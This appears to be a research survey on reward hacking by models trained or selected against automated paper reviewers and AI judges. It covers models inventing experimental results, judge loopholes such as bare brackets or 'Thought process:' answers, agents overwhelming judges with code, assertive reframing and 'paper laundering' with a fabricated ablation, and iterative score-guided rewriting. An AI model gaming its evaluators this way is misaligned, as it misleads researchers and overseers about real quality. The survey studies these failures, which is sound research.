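*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a score can be optimized before true quality falls. It argues that as n grows, expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. It calls the point where expected quality starts to fall the *hacking threshold*, and gives an algorithm for finding it from a sample with known true scores. The argument holds if quality itself reverses at most once as the score rises. Otherwise, expected quality could reverse several times.

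*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew, and that subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers made it rise steadily. In research, the same penalty might count against original papers, because they are unfamiliar too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the safe amount of optimization to the amount of human feedback behind the score. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

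$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Optimizing beyond about $\log M$ therefore brings no further gain and risks a loss. More feedback helps only slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. A general-purpose model that is merely prompted to review papers has no obvious $M$ to put into the formula, so a builder cannot use it to calculate a safe limit.

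The automated reviewer's score keeps rising on both sides of the turning point, so it can't be used to find it. Human reviewers could find it, but their scores are noisy. To detect the gain of 0.38 standard deviations in the worked example with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a team would need about 110 randomly chosen papers and 110 best-of-100 papers, with one human review each. The best-of-100 group alone would require 11,000 drafts, which would cost up to $165,000 at the first AI Scientist's cost of $15 per paper.

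## Selecting and training paper-writing models by reviewer score

Few teams have used an automated reviewer to optimize a model that writes whole papers and then asked people to rate the results. An early example is *CycleResearcher* (November 2024), by Yixuan Weng and colleagues, mostly at Westlake University in China. They used the reviewer's scores to train the model and then to pick the best of its papers.

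### The reviewer and the writer

The reviewer, CycleReviewer, is an open model with 123 billion parameters that the team trained further on ICLR 2024 reviews. They collected 4,991 papers with more than 16,000 reviews and set 782 papers aside for testing. CycleReviewer reads a paper and writes several reviews, from the harshest to the most generous, then a senior reviewer's summary and decision. Its overall score is the average of the simulated reviewers' scores.

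By the usual tests, CycleReviewer was a good reviewer for its time. The team compared one human reviewer's score for each paper with the average of the other human scores. The single human was off by 1.16 points on average and CycleReviewer by 0.92. The abstract claims a 26.89% reduction in error, but these figures give about 21%. Some of the advantage comes from comparing CycleReviewer's averaged score with a single human's score. Its decisions matched the conference's 74% of the time, against 75% for an individual human reviewer and 53% for GPT-4o.

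The writing model, CycleResearcher, has versions with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters. It was first trained to imitate 12,696 accepted machine learning papers. It takes a list of references with their abstracts and alternates between outlining and writing parts of a full paper, starting with the motivation and method and ending with the experiments and conclusion.

For preference training, the team then had the writer produce three papers from the reference list of each of 4,152 recent preprints, and CycleReviewer scored them. The team used the highest-scoring paper in each set as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected example, and dropped the third. After each round of training, the updated writer produced new papers for the next round.

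### The preference loss

The team trained the writer with SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), a method that makes winners more probable relative to losers, and added a second term to keep the training stable:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\right]$$

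Here $x$ is the reference list, $y_w$ the winning paper, $y_l$ the losing one, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the writer gives to a paper. A long paper has a tiny probability because it contains many tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Dividing by the length $|y|$ corrects for this. The constant $\beta$ sets how much differences in probability count, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the winner should lead. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the lead into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss is large when the loser has the higher length-adjusted probability and close to zero when the winner is well ahead.

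The writer can satisfy the first term by making both papers less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, counters this by rewarding the writer for giving the winner a high probability, regardless of the loser's. When the team removed this term, the writer began to repeat itself and make serious errors, and the average review score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

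The reviewer's scores only decide which paper in a pair wins and don't appear in the formula, so a pair scored 5.3 and 5.2 counts as much as a pair scored 7 and 3. Three drafts by one model from one reference list will often score close together, so many winners probably won by luck. Luck tends to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but the writing model learns any consistent quirk in the reviewer's scoring.

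The team also truncated the texts for preference training, to 18,000 tokens for the smallest writer and 10,000 for the other two. The papers and outlines used for imitation had averaged 28,000 tokens. Results come late in a paper, so much of that section was probably cut and didn't contribute to the loss. If so, CycleReviewer's score for a whole paper would have mainly affected how the writer introduces its ideas and methods.

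### Training on invented results

Running experiments for thousands of papers would have taken too long, so the team had the writing model invent the results, which they openly acknowledge. CycleReviewer reads only the text, so the reward could depend on whether the results looked like those in accepted papers, but not on whether they were true.

The winning and losing papers in each preference pair both contained invented results, so preference training could only teach the writer which inventions score well, not to invent results in the first place. The writer could always report a success, whereas a researcher whose method fails has to report the failure or try something else.

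CycleReviewer did not mark the papers down for their made-up experiments. On a scale from 1 to 4, it gave the smallest writer model's papers an average of 2.71 for soundness, compared with 2.70 for 955 preprints by people and 2.83 for accepted papers. Papers by The AI Scientist, which does run its experiments, scored lower, at 2.48, but the comparison is rough because there were only ten of them and they had other weaknesses.

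### A 7.0 from the reviewer and a 4.8 from people

| Papers | CycleReviewer's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers by people | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| All ICLR 2024 submissions | – | 5.5 |
| Preprints by people | 5.24 | – |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, imitation only | 5.12 | – |
| CycleResearcher, after preference training | 5.36 | – |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |

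The CycleResearcher rows are for the smallest model. The larger ones did no better, with the 72-billion-parameter model scoring 5.38 and the largest 5.15. Preference training added 0.24 points and selection another 1.66, so most of the rise came from generating many papers and keeping the highest-scoring one. Even the harshest simulated reviewer gave the selected papers an average of 6.01, higher than the overall average for accepted human papers. But CycleReviewer supplied the training signal, selected the papers and measured the improvement, so its scores would have risen whether or not the papers got better.

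As an outside check, three experts in language technology each rated ten of the selected papers and ten by The AI Scientist under the ICLR 2024 guidelines. CycleReviewer had scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted human papers. The experts gave them an average of 4.8, which is 1.6 points below the average for accepted ICLR papers and also below the average for all submissions.

This is good evidence that the 7.02 was inflated, but much weaker evidence about how selection affected the papers. The experts read at most 30 different CycleResearcher papers. The 5.5 and 6.4 come from ICLR's own reviewers, who read other papers and may have been more lenient than the three experts, whom the team had asked to look for flaws in the experimental design.

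More importantly, the experts rated only papers that CycleReviewer had selected. If they would have given an average CycleResearcher paper 4.2, selection raised the average rating by 0.6 points, about what the simple model of quality plus error predicts for a correlation of 0.15. If they would have given it 5.2, selection lowered the average rating. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities. Having the same experts rate even ten randomly chosen papers would have helped show which is correct.

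The experts did agree with CycleReviewer that CycleResearcher's papers were better than The AI Scientist's, so the reviewer's score still gave some indication of which system people would prefer. But the experts also saw only the text, so their score of 4.8 reflects how the papers read. Anyone who knew where the results came from would presumably have rejected all of the papers.

### The team's own warning

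Weng and colleagues warn that their paper-writing model could *reward hack*, which means exploiting flaws in the reward without doing the task better. They say it might focus on superficial aspects of the writing or repeat patterns that the reviewer overrates. They attribute the risk to keeping the reviewer fixed while the writing model changes, and they plan to update both together.

Whether this would work depends on the reviewer's training data. People could rate the writer's latest papers, and the reviewer could learn from where its scores differ from theirs. The team doesn't mention collecting such ratings, and without them the reviewer would keep changing with nothing to improve its judgement. The team also wants the experiments to be actually run, and an appendix includes one paper for which The AI Scientist's code ran them. That seems the more important fix, because it would at least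 give the reviewer real results to assess.

### Later systems write ideas and plans

There are few direct successors. Most of the other reinforcement learning systems that Wu and colleagues list train models to review papers. Other teams have trained models to write shorter texts, such as research ideas and plans. These take less work to produce and judge, and they contain no results that the model could invent.

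Li, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *LDC*, trained a model to write research ideas using three reward models, one each for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. Some of the novelty labels came directly from conference reviews, and a language model inferred the rest from the papers and their reviews. Training raised the overall rating of one such model's ideas from 5.1 to 5.4 when GPT-4 was the judge, and from 4.4 to 5.3 when human experts were. The human ratings rose more than GPT-4's, the opposite of what one would expect if the model had merely learned to score well with AI judges. The study was small, with ideas based on 30 papers and three experts rating each idea.

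Separate reward models also revealed a trade-off between novelty and feasibility that the team might have missed with a single overall score. When they raised the emphasis on novelty from 1 to 4, the novelty score rose from 6.4 to 7.3 while feasibility fell from 6.1 to 4.9.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, includes the most thorough human check. The writer model receives a research goal and proposes a plan of up to 750 words. For each goal, a language model extracts a rubric of ten requirements for a good plan from a published paper that pursued the same goal. A frozen copy of the original writer then grades the plans, and the reward is the share of requirements that a plan satisfies, minus a penalty if the plan is too long. A model can usefully grade its own plans because only the grader is given the rubric. The training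 method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the writer produce eight plans for each goal and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Twenty-five experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 machine learning goals, written by the model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, a real but modest gain by human judgement. However, they preferred the new plans on feasibility only 36% of the time and found them slightly less clear.

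Goel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as a second grader to score the plans during training, without affecting the reward. After about step 120, the scores from the writer's own grader kept rising, while Claude's stopped keeping up. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the scores from the writer's grader, the weaker of the two. That grader also rated the plans as becoming cheaper and more efficient to carry out, while Claude rated them as becoming less so. The experts' verdict on feasibility fits Claude's ratings.

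The team used the model from step 100, before the two graders diverged. The experts never rated later plans, so it isn't certain that they would have seen a decline. A panel of three AI models, including Claude, agreed only modestly with the experts about which plan was better (a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But a second grader that isn't used in the reward costs far less than 225 hours of expert time, and here it gave the team a reason to stop.

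### Citations as the reward

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations instead of reviews. They trained a judge on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations, then used it to train a model to propose follow-up ideas. For each paper, the model proposes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The larger of two models trained this way beat its untrained version in 81.5% of cases, and the smaller did so in 76.5%.

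Three language models decided these wins by majority vote, with no human ratings, a limitation Tong and colleagues acknowledge. In a control experiment, they trained the larger writer with an ordinary language model as the judge, rather than one trained on citations, and that writer won 73.0% of the time. Training the judge on citations therefore accounts for only 8.5 of the 31.5 points gained over chance (50%). The rest could reflect better ideas or a tendency of language models to rate highly what other language models reward. Human ratings or experiments would be needed to tell which.

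*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. It tested 23 evaluators on pairs of research ideas, including 50 pairs with one idea from a person and one from a language model. Tong's citation judge picked the idea that experts preferred in only 20% of these 50 pairs, which suggests a bias towards machine-written ideas. The judge may have been at a disadvantage, since it learned from titles and abstracts and the test used longer summaries.

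The same benchmark tested CycleReviewer on pairs of ideas, one from an accepted paper and one from a rejected paper, with the results and original prose removed. It picked the accepted paper's idea 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and no existing evaluator got above 62.8%. CycleReviewer was trained to read full papers, so this task was unfamiliar to it. But in a sample of 200 comparisons, people judging the ideas alone agreed with the papers' outcomes 84.5% of the time, so the ideas did contain useful information. CycleReviewer's 74% accuracy on full papers may depend heavily on the results and the writing, which its paper-writing model was free to make up.

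Xin and colleagues also trained their own reward model, which reached 67.8% on those pairs, and used it to pick the best of seven ideas on each of 60 topics. Leaving out ties, two experts preferred its choice to GPT-5.5's in 63.3% of cases, a difference that could be due to chance. They preferred its choice to GLM-5.2's in 68.8%, which was borderline significant. The model also agreed with the experts on 98% of the pairs of human and machine ideas, which is suspiciously high next to 67.8%. Its training data included pairs of this kind, so it may partly have learned to recognize whether a human or a machine wrote an idea. If so, a paper-writing model trained on its scores could raise them by sounding human.

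A reward can also come from experiments. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes *HARPA*, a system that learned to score hypotheses from the outcomes of earlier experiments. People rated its hypotheses as more feasible and better grounded than those of a comparison system, and a research agent completed 20 successful runs with them, compared with 11 for the other system's hypotheses. A writer can't get a successful run by improving its prose, although a successful run doesn't make a hypothesis correct.

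### How training finds a judge's flaws

Experiments outside research writing show in more detail what happens when a model trains against an AI judge. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The developers solved the problem by adding a check on style.

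Training against a better judge helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a medical model trained against a weak grader improved on an independent health test until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A model trained against a stronger grader was still improving at the end of training. The weak grader agreed with a panel of reference models 76 to 82% of the time, and the stronger one agreed 92% of the time. Automated paper reviewers agree with people much less than that, partly because people disagree so much with each other about papers.

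Accuracy alone doesn't predict which judge will fail, however. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge deciding whether each answer was correct. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of a curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". The study covers 14 tricks of this kind and asks which one the model will exploit first. Its answer is the trick with the highest *exposure*, the number of times per training step that the trick is likely to earn a reward:

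$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers in a training step (256 here), $p$ is how often the model produces the trick before training, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of cases in which the judge accepts the trick. A trick that appears in 1% of answers and fools the judge 80% of the time has an exposure of about 2, which is roughly where exploitation began in these experiments.

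Of the 36 main runs, 12 ended in exploitation, and in each of these the first trick to become dominant was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking the tricks by false-positive rate alone would have identified that trick in six runs, and ranking them by the model's starting habits alone would have done so in two. In one comparison, the judge with the higher accuracy on a standard test (97.9% against 93.3%) was also more exploitable. On hard problems, models exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one of three, because the more accurate judge accepted the bracket and "Thought process:" far more often.

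Exploitation happened only on hard problems. GRPO judges each answer against the others in its group, so the credit for an accepted answer depends on how rare acceptance is. With groups of eight, it is

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that the judge accepts. If it accepts one of eight, that answer gets a credit of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, the trick may be the only thing in the group that works.

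Lyu and colleagues also set some of the judges to reject one trick automatically, as a developer might after discovering it. Blocking the trick that had worked in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 of the 300 steps before the model found another. The style check in Gaia2 worked better, perhaps because it covered more than one specific trick.

These results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the team had to plant the tricks in its training data. Without that, the model produced them only 19 times in about 175,000 answers, and runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation. A conference-style score also isn't simply correct or incorrect.

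A paper-writing model may be more likely to learn to exploit its reviewer, though. Language models often produce confident framing and impressive tables without anyone planting them, unlike a stray curly bracket. Papers that deserve high scores are also hard to write, so a draft with an undeserved high score would have few deserving drafts to compete with. Training would be most likely to pick up habits that appear in only some drafts, because a habit found in every draft gives none of them an advantage. Developers could look for such habits before training by counting how often each one occurs in the model's drafts and measuring how much it raises the reviewer's score when nothing else in the paper changes.

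## How wording and framing change the score when the science stays the same

To measure how much a writing habit raises an automated reviewer's score, a developer needs two versions of a paper that differ only in that habit. Several teams have made such pairs by having a language model rewrite real conference papers. They study *presentation-only revision*, which changes a paper's wording, framing or order but not its methods, data or results.

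A score can rightly change when only the wording of a paper does. A reviewer who misread a muddled proof should raise the score after understanding a clearer version. A change in score is worrying when the revision would make no difference to someone who fully understood both versions.

### Where clarity ends

A revision that changes only a paper's presentation can be honest or dishonest. A reasonable test is whether it gives readers a more accurate picture of the work.

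Fixing a paper's grammar is clearly acceptable, but calling the same result "the first" is harder to justify because it adds a factual claim about everyone else's work. If the authors searched the literature and found no predecessor, the word tells readers something true and useful. A writing model given only the manuscript has no way to verify the claim, and if it adds the word because reviewers reward novelty, it is overclaiming.

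Deleting an admitted limitation counts as presentation-only revision, even though it leads readers to think better of the work than they should. The methods, data and results stay the same, and every remaining sentence may be true. Inventing an extra experiment also misleads readers, but that is fabrication, and it changes the reported results.

Many edits are harder to classify. For example, a paper can give two accuracy figures in a table without comment, or add that the new method beats the old one by two points. Both versions are true and contain the same results. Most of the experiments involve roughly this kind of edit.

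### Twelve rewrites of each paper

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* They anonymized 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then each rewrote every paper along six dimensions, one at a time and in both directions. One version might state the paper's novelty more assertively and another more cautiously. Five AI reviewers scored the originals and the 2,880 rewrites under a standard conference prompt and a strict one.

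The writers had instructions to preserve the methods, the reported values and the limits of the evidence. A program checked that citations, equations, code and figure files were still present, but it didn't check the meaning of the prose. The writers could also rework captions, tables and the discussion of results, so some rewrites may have overclaimed rather than just changed the framing.

The figures in the table are averages over both writers, all five reviewers and both prompts. The first two columns of figures compare the rewrites with the original on the 10-point scale. The last two compare the "more" version with the "less" version, first in points and then in the share of reviews that give a 6 or higher, which Li and colleagues call a weak accept.

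| What the rewrite changed | More of it | Less of it | Gap in score | Gap in weak accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 | 13.0 points |
| Assertive claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 | 12.0 points |
| Breadth of scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 | 9.0 points |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 | 1.3 points |
| Formal, technical expression | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 | 1.7 points |
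| Sophisticated vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 | −0.8 points |

The three dimensions with the largest effect on the score all concern how good the work sounds. Vocabulary, which is what people usually mean by polish, had the smallest effect, and making it fancier or plainer barely changed the score.

For claims of novelty and scope, cautious wording lowered scores more than assertive wording raised them. Changing the emphasis on the evidence moved scores about equally in both directions. The largest effects for any single combination of writer, reviewer and prompt were a gain of 0.93 points from emphasizing the evidence and a loss of 0.73 from cautious claims of novelty. The 13-percentage-point gap in weak accepts is between two rewrites, so it overstates what an author could gain. Emphasizing the evidence added 6.9 percentage points relative to the original.

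The reviewers also scored soundness, presentation and contribution separately. The novelty and evidence rewrites changed the soundness and contribution scores more than the presentation score, so the reviewers rated the science in the assertive versions higher, not just the writing.

### Why high scores fell

Rewriting a paper to emphasize its evidence raised its score by an average of 1.05 points under the standard prompt when the reviewer had given the original a score from 1 to 3. The same kind of rewrite lowered the score by 0.19 points when the original had scored from 8 to 10. These results might suggest that gaming is difficult and that good papers have nothing to gain from rewriting.

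But most versions received only one review from each reviewer under each prompt, and that score is partly luck. An original that scored 9 probably had good luck, and a fresh review of the same text would tend to give a lower score. A paper near the top of the scale also has little room to rise. Li and colleagues mention both explanations. When they grouped the papers by human scores instead, the pattern largely disappeared, which suggests that luck explains much of it.

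The gap between two opposite rewrites avoids the problem. If $S_0$ is the original's score and $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the scores of the two rewrites, then

$$(S_+ - S_0) - (S_- - S_0) = S_+ - S_-$$

The original's luck cancels out. For evidence, novelty and scope, the gap had the expected direction in more than 100 of the 120 papers.

Gaming is harder when an author doesn't know which model will review the paper, because a rewrite meant to raise the score could easily lower it. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting and Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed under the standard prompt, all six rewrites meant to be favourable lost points. Of the six, signposting the contributions lost the most, 0.38 points, and cut the share of weak accepts by 20 percentage points. Assertive claims of novelty (−0.15) still scored better than cautious ones (−0.47), but both scored below the original.

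It is also hard to predict which papers will benefit from rewriting. Papers that scored well under the standard prompt mostly scored well under the strict one too, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But the average change in a paper's score after rewriting had a rank correlation of only 0.08 between the two prompts.

### A strict prompt lowers the scores

Under the strict prompt, the reviewer needed concrete evidence to give high ratings and was not to reward presentation unless it affected the scientific assessment. This prompt lowered the rewrites' average score from 6.30 to 4.93, which removed most of the inflation relative to the originals' average human score of 4.8.

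The strict prompt did not reliably make the reviewers less sensitive to framing. The score gap between emphasized and understated evidence was wider under the strict prompt, at 0.72 points compared with 0.46 under the standard one. This may be partly because the standard prompt left little room for scores to rise, since with that prompt Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 98% of the originals at least a 6. A stricter prompt gives more believable scores, but an agent can still raise them by reframing its results.

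### Combining and repeating the rewrites

Li and colleagues also had each writer apply all six favourable changes at once. Opus 4.8's changes raised scores by 0.29 points under the standard prompt and 0.46 under the strict one. GPT-5.5's raised them by only 0.02 and 0.05, less than the average gain when it applied favourable changes one at a time. Both writers had the same instructions, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the writer.

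A second round of the same rewrite, applied to the output of the first, brought Opus 4.8 to 0.41 and 0.62 points, and a third round added little. GPT-5.5 reached only 0.08 and 0.15 points after three rounds.

In another condition, the writer received a review of its first rewrite before producing the second. On average, this worked slightly worse than a second rewrite with no review. But the review came from the writer's own model, which was usually not the model that gave the final score, and the writer was also told to tone down anything described as overstated in the review. The result is therefore little evidence about an agent that revises repeatedly using feedback from the reviewer that will score its paper.

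### Hedging lowers scores

Assertive rewrites change many things at once. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) focused on words that express confidence. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted, in both a confident and a cautious style. The styles differ in their use of *hedges*, such as "may" and "appears", and *boosters*, such as "clearly". Six AI reviewers scored the rewrites.

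All six automated reviewers gave the higher score to the confident version 1.3 to 7 times as often as to the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference, scoring the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious one higher for 6%, with ties for the rest. At an acceptance threshold of 4.5, it accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21% of papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%.

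Cautious wording lowered scores more consistently than confident wording raised them. Compared with the originals, the cautious versions scored significantly lower with all six reviewers, while the confident versions scored significantly higher with only two. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores with all three reviewers tested. Removing boosters made a clear difference with only one, and adding boosters to the cautious versions did not reliably help.

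The cautious rewrites, however, changed the amount of hedging far more than the confident ones did. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6, about nine times as many as the originals. Conference authors hardly hedge to begin with, so there was little to remove in the confident versions. The heavy hedging in the cautious versions might well irritate a human reviewer.

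Hedging also changes what a paper claims, since "the method may generalize" is weaker than "the method generalizes" even if the experiments are identical. An automated check of factual consistency rated the cautious versions as less faithful to the originals (0.90 out of 1) than the confident ones (0.97). A reviewer can reasonably take the authors' doubts seriously, but this becomes a problem when the writer chooses its tone to raise the score.

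Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared styles typical of native and non-native English writers, both grammatical and of publishable quality. None of the six reviewers showed a significant preference. To check that the test could detect one, the team told three reviewers to give weight to linguistic style, and all three then favoured the native style. The lack of preference in the main test is reassuring for people who write in a second language, but the test didn't cover papers with language mistakes.

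Bold framing seems to pay off with people as well. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, measured how boldly an abstract is written for the results it reports. For each of 8,485 ICLR submissions, a language model wrote 30 abstracts from the same methods and results, in styles from cautious to visionary. A second model judged whether the real abstract made stronger claims than each of these. If $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ are the strengths of two abstracts, the probability that the judge picks the first is

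$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_a + \pi_b}$$

Fitting this formula to the judgements gives every abstract a score. Papers with bolder abstracts later drew more citations and media attention, even after the team controlled for peer reviews. Boldness also rose sharply after 2023, which Qiu and colleagues attribute largely to AI writing tools. If they are right, a confident abstract is now a weaker sign of its authors' confidence.

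### Paper laundering

Authors don't need to know any of this to raise their scores. In the paper laundering experiment, Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the source text of a paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a better version. The model rewrote each paper once, with no human editing, for about $0.25. They tested four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on 60 ICLR 2026 papers.

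Across these 24 conditions, the average score rose by 0.45 points. The team picked the papers at random rather than by score, so lucky and unlucky first reviews should roughly cancel out. With every reviewer, more papers gained points than lost them. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which may reflect a bias toward text from their own model family.

Laundering also raised the average similarity between two papers' abstracts and introductions by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. Some convergence is expected when one family of models rewrites every paper, and papers with similar prose can still report different ideas. But if laundering became common, papers would sound more alike and authors who refused to launder would be at a disadvantage, while a conference that accepts a fixed share of papers would accept no more of them than before.

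### Does rewriting make papers better?

Laundered papers might score higher because they are better. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make a paper more readable, but they object to a rewrite that nobody checks, that adds no experiments and that is tailored to the AI reviewer's preferences.

The launderers' edits partly support that claim. The team inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most edits were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But the launderers also added an ablation study with invented accuracy figures to one paper and a new theorem without a proof to another. In a third, they added a section answering hypothetical reviewer questions with generic explanations. In a fourth, on undetectable deepfakes, they added a statement on societal impact, which the team thought was not a bad idea given the topic.

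The invented ablation is fabrication, so laundering changed more than the presentation. The prompts encouraged this by telling the launderer to aim for a 10, resolve every weakness and add missing comparisons, although it could not run experiments. The 0.45-point gain therefore comes from clearer writing, reframing and made-up content, in unknown proportions. We can't estimate how common fabrication was among the 60 papers from five chosen for their large gains, and the team reports no human ratings of the laundered versions.

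Hedging may lower scores even though laundered papers contain more of it. The net gain was about 23 hedging words per paper, which is small compared with the 12 per 1,000 words that the cautious rewrites added. The prompts also asked for appropriately scoped claims, so some of the new hedges may have addressed a reviewer's complaint.

The six-dimension study is a better test of the reply because its writers were not told to add content. Its results suggest that reviewers were not rewarding clearer prose, since the vocabulary rewrites did not matter and the gains did not appear mainly in the presentation score. Rewriting alone did not help either, as the average change from the original across all 12 versions was close to zero under both prompts.

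The reply is most convincing for emphasis on the evidence, which had the largest effect. Good scientific writing tells readers which comparison matters and by how much the method wins, and a version that plays this down may be harder to assess. Without human ratings of the same rewrites, we cannot tell how much of the 0.59-point gap reflects better explanation and how much reflects salesmanship.

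### Polish and confidence

AI reviewers reward polish and confidence less than is commonly claimed. Elegant vocabulary and native-sounding English have little effect on the scores of papers that are already competently written. Confidence matters mostly because papers that lack it score lower. Authors already write confidently, so trying to sound even surer gains them little and lowers their scores with some reviewers.

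The effect of wording is easy to miss in a single paper's score. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review the same paper ten times, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for four of the models and up to 1.24 for the others. The gap between emphasized and understated evidence is of similar size, but it can still influence training over many pairs of drafts. If two drafts report the same experiment and only one includes the caveat that the result may not generalize, the reviewer will more often score the other one higher, and the writer will learn to leave the caveat out.

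## Repeated revision guided by the reviewer's own comments

A writer that rewrites a paper once has to guess what the reviewer will reward. If it can submit draft after draft to the same reviewer, it can find out. The reviewer scores the paper and lists its weaknesses, the writer revises, the reviewer scores the new version, and the writer keeps whichever version did better and starts again from there. If $x_t$ is the best version so far, $x'$ the new revision and $\bar{s}$ the average score from several reviews, then

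$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x' & \text{if } \bar{s}(x') > \bar{s}(x_t) \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reviewer's comments help the writer choose what to change, but a writer that changed sentences at random would still raise the score if it discarded every change that lowered it. Some of that gain would come from scores that were high by chance, so a fair test requires scoring the final version with fresh reviews or a different reviewer.

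Authors at a conference usually see one set of reviews per submission, but a research agent can query its own reviewer as often as its builder likes. An author who runs the same language model can do this too.

### Searching for a better abstract

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, searched over typos, stray punctuation, synonyms and shifts in sentence style, which hardly count as revision. A paper is too long to try changing every word, so they had the reviewer write a review first, then altered the passages that the review echoed. These changes could distort the scores of models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. A typo doesn't make a paper clearer, so better communication can't explain a rise in score that follows one. But they counted a success whenever the total over all the scored aspects rose by at least one point. With eight aspects, that is a small rise, and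 a search that keeps the largest rise could sometimes find one that size by chance.

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) allowed only paraphrases of the abstract. In each of 32 rounds, the writer saw the previous paraphrases with their scores and produced eight new ones, and the reviewer scored each new one eight times, for a total of 2,048 reviews per paper. The papers were preprints formatted for five conferences that had not accepted them, and the AI reviewers had scored all of them below half of the maximum.

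On the ICLR papers, the average score rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the writer. Three doctoral students compared 64 of the new abstracts with the originals and found that the new versions preserved the meaning about as well as ordinary paraphrases do. The gains were smaller with a different reviewer. Averaged over the five conferences, which use different scales, scores rose from 2.7 to at least 4.2 with the reviewer used in the search and to at least 3.2 with the others.

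The same number of ordinary paraphrases, written without access to any scores, reached only 4.6 on the ICLR papers. Kaneko concludes that the reviewer's feedback matters. This follows only if the ordinary paraphrases were also selected for the highest score, which the description leaves unclear. If they weren't, selection could account for much of the gap.

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer queries. Their writer usually tried 20 versions of an abstract and got six reviews of each, which took about five minutes and cost $1 per paper. They compared three strategies: paraphrasing the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the contribution. Writing a new abstract from a summary worked best.

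The main test used 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by AI. With the best of the three strategies for each paper, more than 60% of papers scored higher than before, and about 38% rose by a statistically significant amount. The 60% is little evidence that rewording works, because if it had no effect, the original would be one of four equally good versions, and about 75% of papers would still score higher by chance. The 38% is better evidence, because three tests at the 5% level should produce false positives for at most 15% of papers.

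The reported gains of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini are averages over the significant cases only. If the other papers gained nothing, the average over all papers would be roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points. That is still a large gain for an edit to 3.5% of the text. The ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than the rating for presentation.

The method did less well on 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, which are longer. With Gemini 3 Flash, four papers' scores rose significantly. With GPT-5.4 Mini, only one did, which is about what chance would produce. More computation may help, since 17 times the usual budget added about another point to the score of one paper on which the ordinary search had failed.

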